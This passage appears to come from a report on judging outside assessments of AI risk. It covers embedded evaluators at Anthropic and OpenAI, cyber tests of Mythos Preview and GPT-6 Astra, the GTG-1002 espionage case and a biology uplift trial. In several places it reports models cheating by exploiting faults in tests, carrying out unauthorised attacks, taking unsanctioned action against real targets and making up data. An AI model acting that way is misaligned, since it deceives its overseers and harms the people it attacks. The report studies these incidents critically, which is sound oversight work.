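| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with offices, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Publishes without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Accenture (through Faculty, its AI business) at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | At an early stage, and more limited than METR's | More limited publication rights than METR's |
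| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and records and pre-approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Agreed records and saved versions of the model from that run | Narrower in scope than METR had proposed |
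| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | OpenAI decides what falls within that access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

METR appears twice in the table with different terms, so a reader who learns that METR assessed a model still needs to know which agreement applied. Its arrangement at Anthropic is the best in the table for both access and publication. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The team is kept separate from other METR researchers who collaborate with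 Anthropic, and those researchers cannot see its work.

But Anthropic still chose METR. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The criticism is a reason to want a second evaluator with different ties, though it doesn't show that METR has treated Anthropic leniently.

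Accenture's position is much harder to defend. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture had already announced a separate commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude and the two firms would sell products together. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the open letter rules out. The partnership also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, which, according to Clubic, bar financial or operational dependence on the company.

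Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, and the field needs more trained evaluators than the non-profits can supply. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers, which would reduce its dependence on any one of them. Still, Accenture sells Claude to its clients, so it would hurt its own sales if it found Claude dangerous. Readers should treat a favourable report from Accenture much as they would treat one from Anthropic, unless the report contains evidence that others can check.

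### What "employee-like access" leaves out at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

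Apollo's terms restrict its conversations with OpenAI employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, it has to inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which may well deter employees with something damaging to report. Even when an approved employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

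This rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong and a public report should not repeat office rumours. The right to disclose a refusal is also valuable. But the arrangement works best for claims that leave a trace in documents, and poorly for what outsiders most need to learn from employees, such as which test everyone privately considers useless or which warning a manager ignored. Von Arx similarly says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

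Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire is closer to a contractor than to an auditor, because its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer while the public learns little about how safe they are. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is true, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a future offer remains possible.

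Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners but insists that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones is harsher and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which gives readers a reason to check its account against others, but the restrictions it reports largely match those in the assessors' own announcements. The magazine does not mention who pays the four assessors, which matters as much as their access.

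### Confidentiality and the critics' answer

The companies have real reasons to keep secrets. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could carry that knowledge to a competitor, and some evaluators work with several companies. Reuters reported that the companies discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because of this risk, although it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

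Assessors can also leak secrets unintentionally. In August 2026, METR disclosed that it had had two notable security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key to AI models. Those models were already public, so the theft was much less serious than a leak of an unreleased model would be. Still, a company that gives METR sensitive records has to trust its security as well as its discretion.

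Developers can also cite safety as a reason to withhold details of an assessment. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" from it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

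*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints a German version of METR's statement on the redactions. In this version, METR says that it could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The site is a doubtful source and added its own commentary, so the exact wording deserves caution, but McCandlish's account is consistent with it.

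Critics answer that the information a company most wants to protect is often what outsiders need to judge the risk. For example, the details of how a developer trained a model are a trade secret, but they are also evidence about whether the model has learned to deceive its testers. Critics also object that companies choose their own reviewers. Without law or agreed standards, the company settles the dispute even though it is a party to it.

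Some details should stay secret, as the companies argue, but the critics are right about who should decide. McCandlish gives two reasons for the same redactions, one that serves the public and one that serves Anthropic's sales, and an outside reader cannot tell how much each contributed. Someone without a stake could read the redacted passages and report whether the cuts were justified. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Somebody else would have to check the redactions in METR's own reports.

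Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, because the regulator has the legal power to send them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, includes independent evaluation among its measures but does not specify how to carry it out.

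### How little of this work covers military use

Most of the agreements in the table concern models that act against their developer's wishes. This is relevant to AI military risk when a model carries out a cyberattack nobody asked for, as happened to Hugging Face. But whether a model does this is a separate question from how much it would help someone who wants to carry out an attack, or how reliably it would work for an armed force.

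SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is the embedded assessor whose work falls most clearly within AI military risk. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. SecureBio is in Anthropic's lowest tier, so it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. Caution is reasonable because a careless report on biological weapons could help someone make one, but this justifies removing dangerous details, not a general power to approve the text.

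Older forms of outside testing covered weapons more directly. OpenAI says outside assessors tested GPT-5 for offensive cyber abilities and the feasibility of planning laboratory work, as well as for deception and the ability to work for long periods without help. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the American and British institutes also covered biology and cyber.

None of the embedded agreements, as the companies have announced them, covers target selection or military intelligence analysis. Some of their restrictions would also make these uses hard to evaluate. For example, METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data, which would presumably include a defence ministry's use of Claude. A reader who sees "independently assessed" in a company's pitch to an armed force should therefore ask what the assessor examined, because an assessor may have spent months inside the company without looking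 at anything a soldier would use.

### Commissioning a more independent assessment

The same questions can guide someone who commissions an assessment, such as a parliament, an insurer or a defence ministry.

Under pooled funding, several companies pay into a common fund, and a body that none of them controls hires the evaluators. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". A pool makes it harder for one company to punish an evaluator, but an evaluator may still avoid findings that would anger the whole industry. Government money avoids that problem but brings in the government's own interests.

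Pooling works best when a third party also selects the evaluator, so that no company can pick a lenient one. The third party could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them. The company could object only on stated grounds, such as security or a link to a competitor. But few people are qualified, so a strict rule against past ties could exclude most of them.

A law can help with the selection of assessors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies, which supporters call independent verification organisations, to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. State approval could keep out incompetent evaluators, but if developers can choose among the approved bodies, those bodies have a reason to compete by being lenient. The legal defence makes a lenient certificate more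 valuable. A legislator who favours this approach should also want the state to audit the certifiers and withdraw approval from any whose certified models repeatedly cause harm.

The contract should set the terms of access before the work begins. It should list the records the evaluator will see and give the evaluator the right to draw random samples, as the METR and Redwood team did from the message board. It should also let the evaluator extend the work if those samples reveal a large gap, so that a third visit doesn't require another invitation. In October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. Private interviews would do more than a longer list of approved names, because employees can speak more freely when the company doesn't know about the conversation.

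The contract should specify what the company may remove from the published report, set a deadline for its comments, and guarantee the evaluator's right to describe the effect of any cuts. It should give the company no power over the conclusions. The deadline matters because a company can make a report useless by delaying it until after the model's release. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to meeting these conditions.

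The evaluator should also have the right to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model could complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR declined to treat any of these figures as a robust measurement.

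A contract that required a single number would have forced METR to choose one of three very different answers. A contract that required a verdict of safe or unsafe could be more harmful, since a company could obtain a finding of "no evidence of danger" simply by supplying very little evidence. The evaluator should therefore name the missing evidence and say who could provide it. METR still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion is reasonable, but it requires more trust in OpenAI than one based only on METR's own measurements would.

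Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for describing how much assurance an assessment provides, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. The Hugging Face investigation would rank low on this scale, since it lasted six days and the team could not independently confirm that its transcripts were complete and unaltered. A low rank does not make it a bad investigation, because higher levels cost more and intrude further on the company. A commissioner should choose the level according to how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. A system that helps choose targets might need continuous verification, while a chatbot that drafts an army's press releases does not.

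A defence ministry that commissions an assessment has to check its own staff as well as the vendor. An office that wants to field a system quickly has a reason to choose a lenient tester, restrict the test or classify a bad result. The ministry could let a different office choose the tester, one that will not use the system and whose budget does not depend on the purchase. Secrecy may rule out a public report, but the evaluator could still send the full findings to legislators with the necessary clearance, so that the people who want the system are not the only ones who read them.

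## Comparing company claims about cyberattacks with outside tests

Among AI military risks, readers can most often find evidence that the company did not produce when the risk is cyberattacks. Testers can build a practice network, set a model to attack it and record how far it gets, and software makers publish many of the flaws they fix. But a company's announcement usually contains several claims, and an outside test may bear on only one of them, so the reader should look for outside evidence on each claim.

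### The parts of Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

Anthropic made at least four claims about Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026:

- Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software), including some in every major operating system and browser.
- It was a "leap" beyond earlier models, both in finding vulnerabilities and in developing exploits, which are ways of making use of a vulnerability.
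- It could attack a small, poorly secured company network from start to finish without human help.
- The damage could be severe if models with these abilities spread.

Outsiders could not check the number of vulnerabilities at the time because Anthropic withheld the details. It had a good reason, since the details would have helped attackers. Software makers had yet to fix over 99% of the vulnerabilities, according to a daily.dev summary of Anthropic's technical post. Anthropic did publish a 244-page model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, but this was still the company's own evidence. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

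### What the AI Security Institute's test measured

AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network is most directly relevant to the claim about small networks. The network, called "The Last Ones", has four sub-networks and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

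This result could understate or overstate how well the model would do in real attacks. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably do better. But the model started with access to an undefended network, which made its task easier, and as late as July AISI's ranges still had no defenders or penalties for setting off alarms.

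The test therefore confirms what Anthropic claimed about small, poorly secured networks. It does not show whether the model could break into such a network or stay hidden in a monitored one.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* presented AISI's caveat about well-defended systems as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI's results could not support that claim because its ranges included no hardened network. A defence official who read only the article might have concluded that hardened networks were safe from the model.

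AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, contains results for a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. This version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", the industrial range that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in none.

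Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Completing "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement, because no model had done so before. It has only 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so the number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty.

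Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It explains that some early tests used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April. AISI's first result therefore seems to describe a less capable model than the one Anthropic was warning about. Since a developer decides which version an outside tester receives, a reader should check that the test and the claim concern the same one.

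### Whether Mythos Preview was a leap

AISI also tests models on short security challenges that each cover a few skills in isolation. In AISI's first report, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. The gap is within the margin of error, so OpenAI appeared to have caught up within weeks.

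Epoch AI disagrees. It points out that some of the comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the tests had become too easy to separate the two models. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, mostly on developing exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The seven-month figure is rough, but even the low end of its interval is clearly ahead of the trend.

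Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic built and ran itself. Another is AISI's cyber ranges, so Epoch AI's result is not fully independent of AISI's. AISI also once funded an Epoch AI study of how researchers expect AI to automate their own work. Since that study had nothing to do with Mythos Preview, and the other two sets of tests also favour the model, the finding that it was a large advance in developing exploits seems sound.

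The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for organisations that wanted to secure their software, came with up to $100 million in credits for using the company's models. People who search much harder will find more flaws with almost any good tool. Isolating Mythos Preview's contribution would require giving it and an older model the same code and budget.

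The closest thing to such a comparison comes from curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer wrote that he saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. His assessment is useful because he knows the code and could compare the model with those tools. But curl is among the most heavily audited code in the world, so there may have been little left for any tool to find. A better model's advantage would probably be easier to see on a typical company's software.

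AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. This matters less if AISLE gave the models only short passages of code, because spotting a flaw there is much easier than finding it in a large program. AISLE also has a commercial reason to argue that customers do not need Anthropic's most expensive model.

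Organisations in Project Glasswing were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but these included OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. These organisations are outsiders who have used the model, but Anthropic gave them early access, which they presumably wanted to keep. Mozilla's praise is somewhat more credible than the others' because it drew attention to flaws in Mozilla's own software.

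Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were too. Its advantage may be more that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which would still save people a lot of work. The "leap" is therefore well supported for exploits but disputed for finding flaws.

This outcome is better for Anthropic than it may appear, because the best-supported part of the claim is the part that the company says worried it most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was what most concerned Anthropic in internal testing, and was one of the main reasons for restricting the model's release. But the paper appeared on 22 May, after sceptics had begun to question the launch claims, so Anthropic may have been emphasising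 the ability for which it had the strongest evidence.

### The practitioners who called the fears overstated

On 20 May, Vicens reported for Reuters that early fears about Mythos were "looking overstated". The article quotes several people who work in security, and most of their employers have a stake in the question.

| Speaker | View | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Evans, chief executive of Semgrep | The model is an advance, but nobody knows enough about its effects in the field to justify the reaction | Semgrep sells software that looks for flaws in code, so Mythos is a potential rival |
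| An unnamed vulnerability researcher with early access | AI was already finding more flaws than people could deal with, though Mythos needs less detailed instructions | Unknown, apart from a wish to keep the access |
| Anthony Grieco, chief security and trust officer at Cisco | The model is fast and helps experts reduce false alarms, but getting the most from it takes computing power and a carefully built set-up | Cisco sells network and security products |
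| Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at Halcyon | Attackers are already very good without AI, and most threats do not involve it | Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment |
| Nick Adam of State Street | The computing needs that limit who can use the model will not last long | State Street is a financial firm whose clients rely on its security |

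A security company can profit from fear of hackers, but it can also lose business if customers decide that a general-purpose AI model can do its job. Evans has the clearest commercial reason to play the model down, so when he calls it "a real technical advance", that deserves more weight than his doubts, though the doubts may be right.

None of these people reported a test that contradicts AISI's. They mostly accept that the model is capable but question how much harm it will do, based on their experience of how attacks and repairs work in practice. That experience is valuable because a cyber range cannot measure how quickly a bank repairs its software. But it does not always suggest that the harm will be small. If organisations already know of more flaws than they can fix, a tool that finds more of them could help attackers until those flaws are fixed.

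The lack of a disaster by May was also weak evidence, since Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public and few attackers could have used it. Some sceptics pointed instead to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had launched without a catastrophe. If Epoch AI is right about the gap between the two models, the GPT-5.5 launch is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview than it first seems. Vicens also reports that on 11 May Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown software flaw, which the group had been planning to exploit on a large scale.

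The claim about severe damage was therefore still a forecast in May, and neither side had the evidence to settle it. Later events gave it more support. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) describes analysts' alarm in August after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks that AI had carried out autonomously. The hacks hit real systems, and disclosing them was embarrassing for the companies. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports an open letter in which more than 100 signatories warned that hospitals and other organisations could soon be at risk. The letter adds much less support because OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signatories, so it partly repeats what the developers had already said.

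### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how people had already used a model, whereas the company's claims about Mythos Preview mostly concerned what a model could do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. It calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

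Anthropic was in the best position to know that somebody was using Claude in this way, because it could see the activity on its own service. It acknowledges that it could not see anything else. This matters most for the 80 to 90% figure, which would overstate Claude's share of the work if members of the group also worked by hand or with other companies' models.

Anthropic also doesn't explain what its overall figure of 10 to 20% human effort is a percentage of. In one of its two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%. This may be compatible with the overall figure, since people may have spent more time on other parts of the operation. But a share of the time understates the influence of a person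 who spends ten minutes deciding whether an attack should go ahead.

Even an exact percentage would not measure uplift. Anthropic describes this group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so it might have managed much of the work without Claude. The company also says that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. That may be true, but a case involving a skilled group is weak evidence for it.

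### The complaint about missing evidence

Many security specialists objected that they could not check the account. Reports on hacking groups usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that let other organisations search their own records for the same attackers, but Anthropic published none. The Stack quotes a specialist known as djnn, who complained that little of the information was verifiable and said the paper "smells like bullshit". Anthropic also gave no public grounds for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state.

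Other organisations had recently published more detail. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity reported that a different group, also believed to have links to China, was using language models. Volexity included indicators of compromise, explained its reasoning and admitted that no single piece of evidence could prove its conclusion. Anthropic's omission of such detail is also awkward because the company said it shared such cases to help others "strengthen their own cyber defenses" (Fortune, 2025).

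Anthropic may have had good reasons not to publish the evidence, such as protecting victims or a continuing investigation. It says it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. But it could still have asked an outside security firm to examine the records and report whether they supported the main claims.

Anthropic's record gave the critics another reason for caution. In 2024 its head of security, Jason Clinton, claimed that the company's Opus model could identify complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. According to The Stack, the researcher Sean Heelan then pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix in the company's example. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. This exaggerated post makes the request for evidence more reasonable,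 though it does not show that the GTG-1002 account is wrong.

Critics disagreed about the claims. Murray (2025) writes in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many people in the industry found the claims underwhelming and AI's role unclear, while some respected experts urged defenders to prepare for automated attacks. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reports disagreement about how autonomous the operation was. Most of this criticism concerned how much Claude did and how little Anthropic disclosed, so the attack could still have been real.

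### LeCun's charge and later corroboration

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He told US senator Chris Murphy, who had expressed alarm about the attack, that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because Meta had released models that anyone could download and would have suffered from restrictions on them.

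Accusations about Anthropic's motives cannot establish whether the attack happened. Anthropic's report does not propose restricting open models, though the case could still help someone who wanted such restrictions, since Anthropic could detect and ban the attackers only because they were using a model on its own service. A sales motive is easier to document, because Anthropic describes Claude as crucial for cyber defence, says that its own investigators used it extensively, and advises security teams to experiment with AI.

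Anthropic also admits in the report that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The admission is among the most credible statements in the report because it makes Claude look less reliable and the threat less severe, neither of which serves Anthropic's interests.

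Later evidence makes such a campaign more plausible. AISI's tests in 2026 showed that newer models could complete long attacks on undefended networks, and Google found criminals using AI to discover a flaw. But this evidence concerns other models and attackers, so it cannot confirm what GTG-1002 did. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, covers a later and more dramatic claim, but it also comes from Anthropic, so it does not corroborate the first.

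A statement from one of the organisations the group attacked, or from an authority that examined the evidence, would be better corroboration. Without one, a reader can reasonably accept the word of Anthropic, which runs Claude, that attackers misused it on a large scale, while treating the attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure as the company's estimates.

### GPT-6 Astra and tests on real software

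Newer tests use more realistic targets. Irregular, the commercial tester, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products, including a database system and a browser component. However, Irregular had turned off one of the browser's normal layers of protection for the test, so the browser flaw alone would not give an attacker full control of an ordinary browser.

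Irregular concludes that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. Irregular categorized the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were imperfect. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges and only 30% of the "medium" ones, so the totals are more informative than the scores by category.

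Irregular's separate tests of evasion, which presumably measure how well a model avoids detection, showed almost no progress: Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%. This is an important limit on the other results, because a model could improve greatly on AISI's ranges without becoming harder for a watchful defender to catch.

Irregular, which has OpenAI as a customer, thanks the company for its commitment to testing but doesn't state who paid for this evaluation. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a high score makes the model look both more dangerous and more impressive. Irregular says it is reporting the vulnerabilities to the software makers, whose published repairs may eventually let outsiders check how serious the flaws were.

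AISI reported in September that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A high score for skill does not predict what a model will do without instructions. AISI had also reported in July that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester has to check how a model succeeded as well as how often.

### From capability to danger in the field

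AISI controlled the test conditions, so it could confirm that Mythos Preview was able to take over a network but could not establish how much damage the model would do outside those conditions. GTG-1002 attacked real organisations, but outsiders had too little evidence to work out how much of the damage was due to AI. The real-world danger also depends on who can obtain a model, how quickly defenders make repairs and whether attackers need the model's help.

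Criminals may not need much hacking help from AI. An expert quoted by Computer Weekly says they mostly use AI coding tools for routine administration and basic engineering, because most of the programming in cybercrime is not hacking. An attacker who can already break into a poorly secured company with simple tools gains little from a model that can do the same. The model makes more difference if it lets that attacker reach many more companies at once, or lets someone without the skill attack at all, but AISI's range doesn't measure either effect.

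AISI has produced some evidence from outside its ranges. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to search for faults in a test copy of the institute's research platform, which sits in a defended cloud environment. They found real ones, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The exercise shows that models can help people find weaknesses in a system that professionals already look after, although the staff knew the system and were working with the models.

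AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack in that incident. A testing body gains nothing from admitting that it lost control of a test, so the disclosure is credible. The disclosure is evidence that a model may try to attack real targets, but victims and the people who investigate break-ins are better placed than any tester to measure the harm such attempts cause.

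## Comparing assessments of biological weapons and battlefield use

Assessors cannot release a pathogen or start a war to measure how much AI contributes, so they use substitutes such as harmless laboratory tasks and simulated crises. The choice of substitute leaves much more room for disagreement than testing on a cyber range does. Two honest assessors may reach different answers because they chose different substitutes, so readers should compare their methods before concluding that one of them is biased.

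### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe randomly dividing 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and participants had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

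The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance.

Too few people in either group finished for the trial to rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had also expected the models to more than double the success rate. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

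Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about 6% of the time. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

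Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed if they also had AI, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. The researchers had registered the main comparison in advance, but they devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing results have more freedom to find a pattern, so the 1.4 estimate deserves less confidence than a registered result, although several versions of the model gave similar estimates.

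Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, which novices were unlikely to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. People who have never tried to do laboratory work with a chatbot may likewise overrate its usefulness.

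### Who paid for the trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, and one of the trial's senior authors works at METR. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio (which funds biosecurity work) and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, so AI developers indirectly helped pay for a test of their own products. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and three other technology companies also helped with the study's design and operations.

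Control over publication is a further concern. A ten-person advisory board, including one representative each from the Forum and Sentinel Bio, assessed the risks of publishing the paper and authorised it. The board has a legitimate safety purpose, but outsiders cannot know whether it would have authorised a result that embarrassed the Forum's members. Hong and colleagues disclose these arrangements, but their declaration of no competing interests is hard to reconcile with them.

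A funder that wanted a particular answer would still have had trouble getting it. The researchers registered the main measure before the trial began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. These safeguards protect the 5.2% and 6.6% figures very well, but they protect the choice of design less well. The funders were consulted about the design, although they had no authority over it. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which counts against the idea that the companies wanted an easy test.

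### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic dates its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 to February 2026, the month the trial's results appeared. A system card is the same kind of document as the model card for Mythos Preview. Hong and colleagues cite the Opus 4.6 card, along with documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, when they warn that a model may help less in a laboratory than its strong results on knowledge tests suggest.

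The developers' findings may still be right despite this warning. Participants in the trial used older models, mainly Claude Opus 4 and its contemporaries, and had Opus 4.1 only for the last five days. The trial therefore cannot confirm or refute what Anthropic reports about Opus 4.6 or its successors.

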